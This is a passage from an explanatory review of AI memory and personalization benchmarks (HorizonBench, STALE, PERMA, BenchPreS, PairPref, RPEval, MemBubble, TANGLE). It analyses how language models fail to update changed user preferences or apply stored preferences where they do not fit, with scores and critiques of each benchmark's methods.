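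If the five models had guessed independently, all five would have been wrong on about a third of the questions (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The much lower pass rate suggests that the visible conversation often pointed to the right answer.

The filter also selects questions whose most natural reply is wrong. Suppose almost any model would give Chen quick tips before a debate, and that reply is wrong. The question would pass the filter, and a model that ignored her history would probably get it wrong. Across many such questions, that model would score below the 20% expected from random guessing. Ten of the 25 models in the main test scored below 20%, including GPT-5 at 13.5%.

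GPT-5 scored only 15.4% on preferences that had not changed, so a score below 20% does not by itself show that a model relies on outdated preferences. Average accuracy rose by 11.9 points when the researchers also included questions that only three or four of the five models had got wrong.

### Two measures of a failure to update

Because overall accuracy depends so much on the filter, Li and colleagues also report two other measures:

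Old-value share = wrong answers that choose the old value / all wrong answers

Gap = accuracy on changed preferences − accuracy on unchanged preferences

The old-value share is the percentage of errors in which a model chooses the old value, counted only on questions that offer it. It would be 25% if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. Suppose a model answers 100 such questions, gets 40 right and chooses the old value in 21 of its 60 errors. Its old-value share is 21/60, or 35%. If it also gets 45% of the questions about unchanged preferences right, its gap is 40 − 45 = −5 points.

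PersonaMem's published scores don't distinguish outdated answers from other mistakes, so the first measure is an improvement. However, its 25% baseline assumes that a model that had not seen the history would choose the old value no more often than any other wrong option. The program once assigned the old value to this user, while a language model made up the other wrong values to contrast with the right one, so the old value may suit the user better. Testing models without any history would provide a better baseline, but the paper does not report their old-value share.

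### Results for 25 models

The 25 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the newest dated from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%. On average, the models got 27.9% of the questions about unchanged preferences right and 25.1% of those about changed ones, a gap of 2.7 points before rounding. Every model did worse on changed preferences. The old-value share averaged 29.2% and was above 25% for every model.

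These effects are consistent but small. The models got about three-quarters of the questions about changed preferences wrong, so picking the old value in 29% of those wrong answers instead of 25% adds about three outdated answers per 100 questions. They also missed 72% of the questions about unchanged preferences, so most of the difficulty isn't due to preference changes.

The old-value share also depends heavily on which model wrote the questions:

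| Question writer | Old-value share | Gap, in points | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.6% | −2.5 | 2,212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.7% | −2.8 | 1,052 |
| o3 | 38.2% | −2.9 | 981 |

Almost all of the excess comes from the questions written by o3, which make up less than a quarter of the benchmark. On the other questions, models chose the old value about as often as any other wrong option. The gap is similar for all three question writers, so it is the more robust finding.

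Li and colleagues then varied the conditions. The first three rows below use only o3's questions, while the last two use separate sets:

| Condition | Unchanged | Changed | Gap, in points | Old-value share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 28.9% | 26.0% | −2.9 | 38.2% |
| Preferences stated outright | 29.0% | 27.2% | −1.8 | 49.7% |
| Preferences only hinted at | 28.6% | 25.0% | −3.6 | 58.8% |
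| Preference expressed within the past 14 days | 31.4% | 25.7% | −5.7 | 47.7% |
| Looser filter | 40.3% | 37.9% | −2.5 | 54.3% |

The gap persists in all of them. With recent preferences and shorter histories, models did slightly better on unchanged preferences but not on changed ones, as expected if finding the information is only part of the problem. However, that set has only 233 questions about changed preferences.

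The old-value share is harder to interpret because it rose both when the researchers made preferences more explicit and when they made them less explicit. They suggest that explicit wording makes the old value stand out, while hints make the new value harder to infer. Both explanations are plausible, but the rewriting itself may also have had an effect.

Repeating the new value did not reliably help either. On questions written by o3, average accuracy was 20.8% when the new value appeared in the history more often than the old one, and 34.4% when the old value appeared more often. The pattern was the same on Claude's questions, but on Gemini's, accuracy was slightly higher when the new value appeared more often.

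### Stating the change

A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence that models fail to infer changes. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues kept only the conversations that expressed the old value, the one that mentioned the event, and any later ones that expressed the new value. This reduced the median input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. They then added one sentence in which the user said that the preference had changed after the event and named the new value. They tested two much newer models:

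| Input | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and the added sentence | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help here, although it had helped every model on CUPID. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. Both models therefore had trouble inferring the new preference even when given all the relevant evidence.

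The researchers tested whether any extra sentence would have the same effect. On 195 of the questions, a paraphrase that conveyed the new value without naming it added 16.9 points for GPT-6 Astra, while a remark about clearing out an email inbox after the event made almost no difference. For Gemini 4 Argon, the paraphrase added 6.7 points and the inbox remark 4.6. The inbox remark also mentioned the event, so it may have worked as a reminder. Gemini 4 Argon scored only 5.6 points higher with the change stated outright than with the inbox remark, so part of its 11-point gain may not come from learning the new value.

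In 109 of the 200 questions, the event was the only evidence of the change. Given the relevant conversations without the added sentence, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.2% on these questions and Gemini 4 Argon scored 51.4%. On the other 91, where a later conversation also expressed the new value, they scored 35.2% and 65.9%.

GPT-6 Astra still missed half of the questions after the user had stated the new preference. This may be partly because some of the options are unclear. When the two models read each option on its own and chose which of the five values it matched, they picked the intended value about 82% of the time. A model may also identify the preference correctly but rate another reply as better for the moment.

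### Why retrieval and memory systems do not help

Systems usually handle a long history by searching it. Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten messages chosen by keyword search, similarity in meaning or recency. Every method lowered accuracy on changed preferences for all five models tested. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%, depending on the method.

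The search tools look for text that resembles the question. Chen's request for a confidence jolt has little in common with a conversation about a restaurant fire in which she doesn't say what kind of support she wants. Keyword search retrieved the conversation about the event for 18.5% of the questions, compared with 22.1% for a random selection of the same size. Earlier remarks about the preference are easier to match, and some express the old value. With retrieval, the old-value share rose to between 37% and 47%.

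Retrieval improved scores on PersonaMem, where the user states the new preference in words that a search can match. On HorizonBench, even a search that found the event every time would not be enough, because the two newer models often failed when given all the relevant conversations.

Mem0 has to select which facts to store before it receives the question. With GPT-4.1 answering from its memories, it scored 19.9%, about the same as GPT-4.1's 19.3% with the full history. In another test, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon took notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any preference that had changed and why. They then answered from their notes and scored 21.5% and 42.0%, respectively, 5.5 and 16 points lower than when they read the conversations directly. A model that misses the implication of an event while taking notes may leave the event out, making it impossible to infer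 the change from the notes.

### Checking the answer key

Each history is about as long as a 400-page book, so for 60 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues showed three annotators only the user's profile, the preference being tested, its old value and what the user said about the event. The annotators then chose which of the five values described the user after the event.

A majority of the three annotators chose the answer key's value on 86.7% of the questions, and all three did on 70.0%. A single annotator who guessed would match it 20% of the time. People would therefore also infer most of the new values from the event, at least when someone has picked out the event for them.

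The annotators had an easier task than the models. They saw one event next to one preference, which suggests that the two are connected. The models had to notice the event among thousands of messages and decide whether it affected the preference. The study also left out unchanged preferences, so it does not measure how often people would infer a change that had not happened.

Disagreement over the answer key could explain the small gap in accuracy between changed and unchanged preferences. Models' accuracy on unchanged preferences is 27.9%. If they did equally well on changed preferences, except that they always missed the 13.3% of questions on which the majority did not support the key, their accuracy on changed preferences would be 0.867 × 27.9%, or 24.2%. The gap would then be 3.7 points, larger than the one observed, even if models never failed to update.

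On the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed with the answer key, the 25 models averaged 29.9%, slightly above their average for unchanged preferences. This sample is too small to establish that a better key would eliminate the gap between changed and unchanged preferences. The results from adding a sentence that states the change are stronger evidence that models fail to infer changes. On the same 42 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3% with the full history and 57.1% with the relevant conversations and the added sentence.

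### Updating or stereotyping

HorizonBench produced the chief executive's new preference by prompting a language model to invent an event that would change the old one. The answer key therefore records a language model's prediction of how a promotion affects someone. The annotators' agreement shows that people often make similar predictions, but they may agree because they share the same stereotypes.

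Some inferences depend less than others on assumptions about a group. A gluten allergy rules out ordinary pizza for anyone who has it. A user promoted to chief executive can still have Socratic discussions, so inferring that they no longer want them depends on a view of what executives are like or how busy they are. A diagnosis can prompt either kind of inference. Developing diabetes gives an assistant good reason to reconsider its restaurant suggestions for the user, but little reason to assume that the user now wants a gentler tone.

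In HorizonBench's generator, 85% of life events leave every preference unchanged, so an assistant that knows only that an event has occurred would usually be right to keep the old preference. Yet 59% of the benchmark's questions concern preferences that have changed. A model trained on them might learn to revise a user's preferences after every promotion. The questions about unchanged preferences would discourage this only if they included users who went through a seemingly relevant event and kept their preference, and Li and colleagues do not report how many of these questions do.

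The user's later behavior is better evidence than the event alone. If the new chief executive cuts a Socratic exchange short and asks for the main points, the assistant has evidence of her own preference rather than a generalization about executives. Until then, a profile could keep the old preference and note that she has changed jobs and may want something different. HorizonBench gives no direct credit for this caution, because the answer key contains only the new value.

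### STALE: when an event rules something out

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for implied changes. The new information has to make the old information untenable without openly contradicting it, and reviewers rejected pairs that were only loosely associated. In one of the 400 scenarios, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. Not every example clearly meets the standard. In another, the assistant is supposed to infer that a user has left Portland because they found a bark scorpion in their boot, although the user might be traveling.

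Some scenarios replace a value directly, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In others, such as the broken leg, a change in one matter affects another. Each scenario has three questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also wrote the questions, had the best results of the models tested without a memory system:

| Question | Example | Direct change | Knock-on change |
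|---|---|---|---|
| Does the old information still hold? | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| A request that assumes it does | Suggest a scenic cycling route to work. | 30% | 14% |
| An ordinary request | How should I get to the office tomorrow? | 71% | 55% |

Its average was 55.2%. Even a model that identifies information as outdated when asked about it will often accept the same information when a request includes it.

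Chao and colleagues also examined how LightMem, the memory system that deletes the older of two conflicting entries, handles implied conflicts. It retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions but answered more than half of those incorrectly. When new evidence arrived, LightMem's search found the old entry 60.5% of the time, but the system marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating, and a rule that favors the newest value has no effect if the system does not detect a conflict.

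The researchers' own prototype, CUPMEM, looks for affected memories whenever new information arrives. It can keep a memory, archive it, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. GPT-4o mini scored 68.0% with CUPMEM and 8.7% without it. Most of CUPMEM's advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro came from rejecting false assumptions. On ordinary requests, it scored 32% for direct changes and 43% for knock-on changes, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

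The broken leg also shows why archiving a memory can be better than deleting it. The user can't cycle for now but may still love cycling and return to it when the leg heals. As *PACMI* (2026) points out, a memory that should no longer guide decisions may remain valid as a historical record. STALE tests systems while the new circumstances still apply, so it would not penalize a system for permanently deleting the record that the user loves cycling.

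### PERMA: preferences that build up gradually

Many preferences emerge gradually, without a single event that changes them. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates ten users whose preferences first appear in one conversation and gain detail in later ones. One user starts with large hotel chains such as Radisson and Hyatt, later asks for boutique hotels with a rich cultural heritage, and then wants somewhere to stay in Rome. The newest-value rule would discard the chains, but the boutique request may have applied to one trip or added another kind of hotel the user likes.

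PERMA tests models before the relevant preferences have appeared, just after the last relevant conversation, and at the end of the history. On requests about a single subject, the best model, Kimi K2.5, chose the right one of eight options 88.2% of the time. This score is not comparable with HorizonBench scores, because PERMA has much shorter histories and tests whether a model can combine details rather than infer a new preference that the user never stated.

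### Could asking the user score?

Each of the five options in a HorizonBench question commits to one preference value, so a model cannot ask Chen whether she would like a plan or a story. A model that stored only the current value could get full marks, provided it had inferred that value correctly.

STALE allows a little more uncertainty. A model passes the direct question if it recognizes that the old information may no longer be valid. When a request assumes that the user still rides to work, replying "Is your leg healed enough to cycle?" would probably also pass, because it acknowledges the injury. For an ordinary request, however, the judge looks for a suitable recommendation and fails vague replies, so a question on its own would probably fail.

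PERMA's multiple-choice test penalizes asking the user questions, because the correct option must complete the task without expressing uncertainty or making further requests. A separate interactive test is more forgiving, because a simulated user can correct the assistant over several turns. With MemOS, a memory system that shares an author with PERMA, the assistant satisfied the user on the first reply in 54.8% of single-subject tasks and within two replies in 80.1%. The user volunteers these corrections, so the test measures recovery from a poor answer more than the ability to ask a good question.

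A scoring rule could give credit for a good question by weighing a penalty for interrupting the user against the penalty for a wrong answer. Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, and let c be the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for a wrong answer. If the user's reply would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when 1 − p is greater than c. Gemini 4 Argon answered 58% of the 200 HorizonBench questions correctly from the relevant conversations alone. An assistant with the same accuracy should ask unless the penalty for asking is more than 42% of the penalty for a wrong answer.

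## BenchPreS and PairPref: when a stored preference should not be applied

A model can remember a preference and still err by applying it where it does not belong. Most of the benchmarks described so far can hardly detect this error, called over-application. PrefEval's adherence score rises whenever a model follows the stated preference, and in CUPID the preference tied to the named context always applies.

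*PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether model judges notice when an assistant misapplies a stored preference, gives the example of a user with severe social anxiety who can only manage private one-on-one sessions. She once mentioned that she prefers female practitioners "if possible". When she urgently needs a dermatologist, an assistant that filters mainly by the doctor's gender over-applies that preference.

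### Messages to other people

In *BenchPreS*, an assistant writes messages on a user's behalf to recipients such as a loan officer, a landlord or a court clerk. Each of its ten simulated users has a memory of about 152 entries. Most are facts that a message might need, but five are preferences about how the assistant writes: a role, a format, a tone, a marker such as emojis, and a nickname. With 39 combinations of recipient and task, the benchmark has 10 × 39 × 5 = 1,950 decisions to score.

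For each decision, a human label records whether the preference suits the message. A model judge, DeepSeek-R1, checks whether the message reflects the preference. Two rates combine the results:

Misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences applied / all unsuitable preferences

Appropriate application rate = suitable preferences applied / all suitable preferences

Suppose a user has five stored preferences: a comedian's perspective, a school newsletter format, a humorous tone, bold text, and being called Rambo. He asks for a letter to a tax official about a discrepancy, and only the bold text suits the recipient. The model writes an ordinary letter with the key figures in bold, but opens with a joke and signs it "Rambo". It applied the one suitable preference and two of the four unsuitable ones, so its appropriate application rate is 100% and its misapplication rate is 50%. A model that applied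 all five preferences would score 100% on both, and one that ignored them all would score 0% on both. The difference between the rates is zero in both cases, so it is more informative than either rate alone.

The ten models tested all have newer successors:

| Model | Misapplication | Appropriate application | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 34.9 |
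| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 26.5 |
| K-EXAONE | 60.3% | 86.1% | 25.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.2% | 81.5% | 13.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.3% | 87.4% | 13.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5% | 49.8% | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0% | 68.8% | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 84.6% | 82.9% | −1.8 |

All ten models could list every preference when asked, so forgetting does not explain these results.

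BenchPreS concludes that models which follow preferences more strongly also over-apply them more, as if each model had a single setting for how much to personalize. Across models, this conclusion depends heavily on Mistral 7B, a small, older model that applies few preferences, whether suitable or not. The correlation between the rates at which models apply suitable preferences and misapply unsuitable ones is 0.49 with Mistral 7B and only 0.07 without it. Six of the models apply between 86% and 89% of suitable preferences, yet their misapplication rates range from 41% to 86%. Comparisons within a model are better evidence for the conclusion. Turning on reasoning in two model families raised both rates.

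The published rates also show that a score based only on adherence would reverse the order of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. On average, 1.7 of the five preferences suit a given message. If the benchmark only counted preferences followed, Gemini 3 Pro would score about 87% and GPT-5.2 about 57%. But GPT-5.2 correctly decides whether to apply a preference about 69% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro only about 39%.

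The standard prompt tells models that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". Adding an instruction to include only preferences that suit the task cut Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication rate from 86% to 13%, while its appropriate application rate fell by only four points. GPT-5.2's misapplication rate fell less, from 41% to 22%. If both rates depended only on how strongly a model personalizes, misapplication would not have fallen so much more than appropriate application.

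### The same request in two situations

*PairPref* keeps the memory and the request fixed and changes only the circumstances. In one example, a user thinks food isn't worth ordering unless it is mouth-numbingly hot, and asks, "What should I order?" In the first situation, the user is choosing dinner for one at a noodle place. In the second, the user is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The user has the same preference in both situations, but it should guide the answer only in the first.

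There are 1,227 such pairs, built around 45 preferences. The model also receives 15 other memories. In the selection test, it chooses from the same four replies in each situation:

- a Sichuan hot pot at the highest heat level
- a medium hot pot with the chili oil kept separate, which acknowledges the preference but departs from it
- a mild beef noodle soup
- an unrelated remark about pizza delivery

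A pair counts as a success if the model chooses the hottest dish for the solo diner and either of the two milder ones for the shared bowl. A model that always chooses the hottest dish gets half the situations right but fails every pair.

In the free-response test, the model writes its own answers. A pair succeeds if the first answer uses the preference, the second does not, and both suit their situations. The first three columns of results below come from the selection test and the last two from free responses:

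| Model | Follows preference when it fits | Follows it when it does not | Pair success | Uses it in both answers | Pair success, free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0% | 18.3% | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1% | 18.4% | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
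| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4% | 23.0% | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6% | 20.3% | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Models that chose the right replies often failed to write suitable ones themselves. On pairs where a model had chosen correctly, it still used the preference in both of its written answers 72% to 92% of the time. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee has just enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 selected the urn coffee from the list, but in its own answer it advised skipping the urn and walking to another shop.

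The selection scores partly reflect the models' common sense about the situations. Without any memories, five of the models chose the preference-following reply in 30% to 40% of the situations where it fits and in 2% to 3% of those where it doesn't. This difference accounts for more than half of the gap in their results with memories. Adding the memories raised the rate in situations where the reply doesn't fit to between 15% and 23%, and this increase measures over-application more directly.

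The free-response scores are harder to interpret. A pair fails if the answer in the second situation relies on the preference even implicitly, so a reply that suggests a medium hot pot with chili oil on the side might fail, though it counts as correct in the selection test. DeepSeek V4 Flash graded the answers, and the researchers did not check its grades against human ones. Still, the written answers clearly depend on memory, because they seldom matched the preference when the researchers removed the memories.

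A classifier that only had to decide whether the preference applied did much better. It predicted that the preference applied in 87.9% of the situations where it did and 25.2% of those where it did not, a gap of 62.7 points. No model's gap exceeded 14 points in free responses. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) also measures the decision to apply or suppress each preference as a separate stage, to locate where the error arises.

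Prompting helped less here than with messages to officials. An instruction that distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies raised GPT-6 Astra's free-response success from 17.9% to 26.8% but slightly lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The conventions for writing to a tax official are well known, whereas the noodle question requires the model to work out what a companion's hiccups mean for the order.

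### Ignore, support or dominate

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, call this error irrational personalization and explain it through the way people phrase requests. Suppose a user who likes strongly rhythmic music asks for audio to help them sleep. A search of the user's memory retrieves the preference because both concern music, and the assistant recommends fast tracks. A human listener would reason that someone who wanted fast tracks would have asked differently. If i is the user's intent, q the request and m the memory, then:

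P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) · P(i | m)

The last term is the probability that this user has the intent. The term before it is the probability that a user with that intent would phrase the request this way. An assistant that ignores the phrasing will recommend whatever the user usually likes.

The RPEval benchmark sorts preferences into three classes. When a user asks about holiday dining, the assistant should ignore a habit of eating fast food on weekdays. A liking for spicy food should support the answer, so spicy dishes can appear alongside others, while vegetarianism should dominate the answer. BenchPreS has only two labels, so it cannot distinguish a response that includes options matching a preference alongside others from one that includes only matching options.

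RPEval calls the latter error a filter bubble when general suggestions would also suit the user. In one example, a parent who likes high-protein food asks for fresh, healthy dishes for a child who has come to like vegetables. GPT-4.1 suggested chicken rolls, a beef salad and a stir-fry with shrimp, all of which combine vegetables with the high-protein food the parent likes.

The test set has 953 combinations of a preference and a request. The four models tested, the newest of which was GPT-5, are now out of date. They correctly identified only 6% to 38% of the preferences to ignore, compared with 86% for people. When given three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, GPT-5 never dismissed them all, while people did 75% of the time. Feng and colleagues report that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score when given only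 one preference.

Their remedy has the model estimate the two terms of the formula separately before it answers. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, this raised the share of preferences handled correctly from 55% to 83%. When the model was simply reminded to judge whether each memory applied, the share fell to 24%.

### How memory narrows the answers

Over-application may not show in a single response, because recommending a user's favorite musician is often reasonable, but it becomes clear when the model recommends the same musician every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore measured in *MemBubble* how much memory reduces the variety of a model's answers. They extracted preferences from 985 real conversations and wrote 1,000 open-ended questions, each about the same category as a preference but in a different setting. They placed each conversation among unrelated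 ones and sampled ten answers per question. A model judge then grouped answers that would give the user essentially the same information.

One measure is the number of groups. The other is entropy, which also reflects how evenly the answers are spread, where pⱼ is the share of answers in group j:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

In one example, a user had called the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny a genius who opened new musical horizons. GPT-5.6-Luna was then asked ten times to name a musician to represent a country at a cultural diplomatic event. Without memory, it named Yo-Yo Ma seven times and three other musicians once each, which gives four groups of answers and an entropy of 1.36 bits. With Mem0, it named Metheny all ten times, which gives one group and an entropy of zero. When a plain search supplied the old conversation, four of the ten answers had Metheny, an American, representing France.

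The table gives the average change for six models, compared with having no memory:

| What the model receives | Number of distinct answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | +1.8% | +2.4% |
| MemoryOS | −16.5% | −21.8% |
| Plain search | −17.1% | −22.8% |
| MemoryBank | −28.6% | −39.6% |
| A-Mem | −28.7% | −39.9% |
| Mem0 | −33.9% | −46.7% |

The full history contains the same preference but did not narrow the answers on average. Much of the narrowing therefore seems to come from how memory systems select and condense the history. These systems place "considers Pat Metheny a genius" next to the request without most of the conversations that surrounded it. Instructing the model to give novel answers had little effect.

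These figures apply to questions that Tan and colleagues chose for drawing varied answers without memory. A narrower range of answers is not always a mistake, since some users would be glad to see their favorite. The researchers also concede that whether a preference applies to a particular question is debatable.

Over-application differs from flattening in the strict sense. The noodle lover's taste for heat is constant, settled and consistent with the rest of the record. The model's mistake is to choose on that taste alone when the choice also depends on the companion. A model whose profile held one value per matter could earn full marks on BenchPreS and PairPref if it judged each situation well. But both benchmarks penalize a model that acts on a stored value everywhere, as though one taste described the whole person, whereas a benchmark that only counts preferences followed would give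 that model full marks.

### Who decides that an application is wrong

Users may want an assistant to apply their stated preferences by default. Someone who has told it to use emojis can reasonably expect to see them, and can quickly delete one from a draft. An assistant that second-guesses its instructions is harder to predict, and may write a duller letter than the user wanted. On this view, some of the misapplications above are cases of the assistant doing what the user asked.

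The argument is stronger for replies to the user than for messages to other people. Many preferences in BenchPreS concern the assistant's "responses", and a user who enjoys a comedian's perspective in chat hasn't clearly asked for one in a letter to a tenant screening company. Evidence from users doesn't support a uniform default either. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues compared the personalization people wanted with how chatbots behaved, and found that people wanted more of it for some tasks, such as suggesting cuisines, and less for others. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), participants valued continuity from AI companions, but one complained of still getting a reminder not to have anything cold after asking for something iced to cool down.

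In these benchmarks, annotators decide whether a stored preference should be applied. For BenchPreS, three of the paper's authors labeled the preferences independently. All three agreed on 94.3% of the candidates, and they dropped the rest.

In RPEval, two annotators labeled each item without seeing the language model's label. An annotator who disagreed with the model then read its rationale and could either change their label or keep it. The three labels initially matched on about 92% of the items. The researchers kept another 4.4% after annotators changed their labels to match the model's, and discarded the 3.8% still in dispute. Reading the rationale may have encouraged annotators to defer to the model. People also score high on RPEval partly because this process removed the items that annotators disputed.

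In PairPref, language models wrote and checked the labels. Two annotators later reviewed 200 pairs and agreed with each other on 99% of judgments about whether a preference applied. In 180 pairs, both found that the preference applied only in the intended situation, but in 16 they found the reverse. The researchers had revised 107 of the 200 pairs before the review, but the models' scores come from the original versions. All 93 unrevised pairs passed.

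The users are invented, so none of these annotators was judging their own preferences. The filters also remove cases on which reasonable people differ. BenchPreS leaves out messages negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner, because the right tone depends on the relationship. PairPref's free-response scores leave out pairs in which an answer offers one option for eating alone and another for eating with company, without choosing between them. This rule and the exclusion of invalid outputs removed 6% to 18% of the pairs, depending on the model.

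## TANGLE: conflicts with no single right answer

TANGLE, which Yang and colleagues released in August 2026, consists of 541 cases in which a user's stored memories conflict and the request doesn't show which one applies. Benchmark designers usually drop cases like these because nobody can say which answer is right. TANGLE has no answer key, so model judges grade how each response handles the conflict.

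### Context, phase and source

The cases belong to 40 simulated users and cover 46 matters, from sleep and spending to custody arrangements. The model receives the request with 8 to 11 memories about the matter and six distractors, all in one shuffled list. No single memory gives the conflict away. Each type of conflict has its own hidden variable:

| Type | Cases | Hidden variable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
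| Context | 193 | The situation the request is about | Avery perfects some tasks, does the minimum on others, and asks how to schedule a week of research, volunteering and chores. |
| Oscillation | 121 | The user's current phase, and whether it will last | Paula filters her email strictly after missing a bill, stops once the crisis is over, and asks how to keep urgent messages from getting buried. |
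| Source | 227 | Which source to trust | A clinic record rules out ibuprofen for Elena's daughter. Elena says the pediatrician advised it, and she asks for safe instructions for home and daycare. |

In a context conflict, a user's preference depends on context that the request leaves out, and the obvious guess about which context matters can be wrong. For example, a user named Avery repeatedly refines a research framework to exacting standards and takes great care over a roommate's budget spreadsheet, but gives a client a minimal set of slides. Avery's effort depends on how much the task means to Avery, so knowing that a task is for work does not help predict it.

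Paula has gone through the same cycle three times. She wants strict filtering after a loss and none in calm periods, and each relaxed period has ended in another missed or nearly missed message. Her behavior could be mistaken for a contextual preference, but neither setting works for her for long. An assistant that simply matched her current phase could lead to another late fee.

In Elena's case, the clinic record looks more official than her memory, but she suspects that staff confused her daughter with a patient with a similar name. Pharmacy records fit her account, although they show only that someone bought ibuprofen. Just over half of the source conflicts involve two sources, and the rest involve three or four.

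### The five scores

Each response gets five scores from 0 to 4, for a total of up to 20. The wording of the scoring guide depends on the type of conflict. For oscillation, it runs roughly as follows:

| Score | What earns 1 | What earns 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the conflict | Advice that reflects the history without mentioning any inconsistency | Naming what keeps changing and giving the number or length of the cycles |
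| Explaining it | A circular explanation | Comparing several causes and arguing from the memories for the likeliest |
| Calibrated confidence | A generic hedge | Separating what will probably last, what is risky and what to test |
| Targeted questions | A question about something else | Asking about every key unknown and explaining how the answers would change the advice |
| Faithfulness to memory | An invented detail in advice that is otherwise partly grounded | Only claims about the user that the memories support |

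In one case from the paper's appendix, Riley, a cashier and student, wants to keep improving at the piano around work shifts, classes and a crowded home. The memories show that Riley has repeatedly given up and restarted the same 30-minute routine, and that one attempt lasted about five weeks. Riley's request suggests that the schedule is the problem, but the memories don't show that shifts or classes caused the earlier lapses.

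GPT-4o recommended shorter sessions, a timetable built around shifts and classes, a clear piano bench and a record of small gains. This is sensible advice for almost any busy beginner, but the response does not mention that the same routine has failed before or address why. The judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, gave it 8 and 9 out of 20.

A stronger response might begin, "You've restarted the same 30-minute routine several times, and one attempt lasted about five weeks." It could say that the fixed routine is more likely than the timetable to be why Riley keeps stopping, because the format never changed, and then ask what happened in the week Riley stopped. If a new shift got in the way, the sessions should move, and if Riley was bored, the material should change. Meanwhile, the response could suggest trying a different format for two weeks. Under the guide, this response would earn full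 or nearly full marks on all five scores.

GPT-4o also answered Riley's request with the six distractors added to the memories. This time it suggested pop arrangements, printed fingering guides and daytime practice, all of which match things Riley had said. The response was more personal, but it still did not explain the lapses:

| Score | GPT-5.4, no distractors | Opus 4.7, no distractors | GPT-5.4, six distractors | Opus 4.7, six distractors |
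|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the conflict | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Explaining it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Calibrated confidence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Targeted questions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Faithfulness to memory | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 11 | 7 |

One judge raised its total by three points and the other lowered it by two. Both agreed that the new details came from Riley's memories, but they disagreed on whether the response had explained anything.

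In 62 source conflicts about medical care or authorization, the judges also label the response safe, partial or unsafe, but this label does not count toward the total. Telling Elena to give ibuprofen because she has bought it before would treat a purchase as medical approval.

### Results with complete memory

Yang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and GPT-4o, all of which now have newer successors. Even when the models received every relevant memory, the best of them averaged less than 15 out of 20 under both judges. These are the averages for all five:

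| Conflict | GPT-5.4 as judge | Opus 4.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 14.79 | 14.96 |
| Source | 11.92 | 11.58 |
| Oscillation | 10.81 | 10.14 |

Every model was weakest at asking targeted questions. The models were much better at noticing a conflict than at adjusting their advice to it. The gap was largest for oscillation, where they averaged about 3.5 for faithfulness but only 0.65 to 1.03 for confidence and 0.65 to 0.69 for questions. A typical response therefore recounted the user's history accurately, then recommended a fixed plan without considering whether it would last given that history.

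The gap between the types may partly come from the scoring guide. A single piece of "if this, then that" advice earns a 3 for confidence in a context conflict, while a 3 in an oscillation requires several statements of uncertainty, each tied to the user's past behavior. The requests also differ. When a user asks for help getting a routine working, a model that supplies a plan without asking questions is doing what the user literally requested.

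Adding irrelevant memories as distractors lowered scores slightly. Across 60 cases, the average total fell from 13.26 with no distractors to 12.63 with six under GPT-5.4, and from 13.35 to 12.48 under Opus 4.7. The paper concludes that distractors disrupt how a model reasons after noticing a conflict more than whether it notices one. GPT-5.4's scores fit that conclusion, with the questions score falling by 0.20 and the perception score by 0.09. Under Opus 4.7, however, perception fell slightly more than questions (0.15 against 0.13).

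### What memory systems lose

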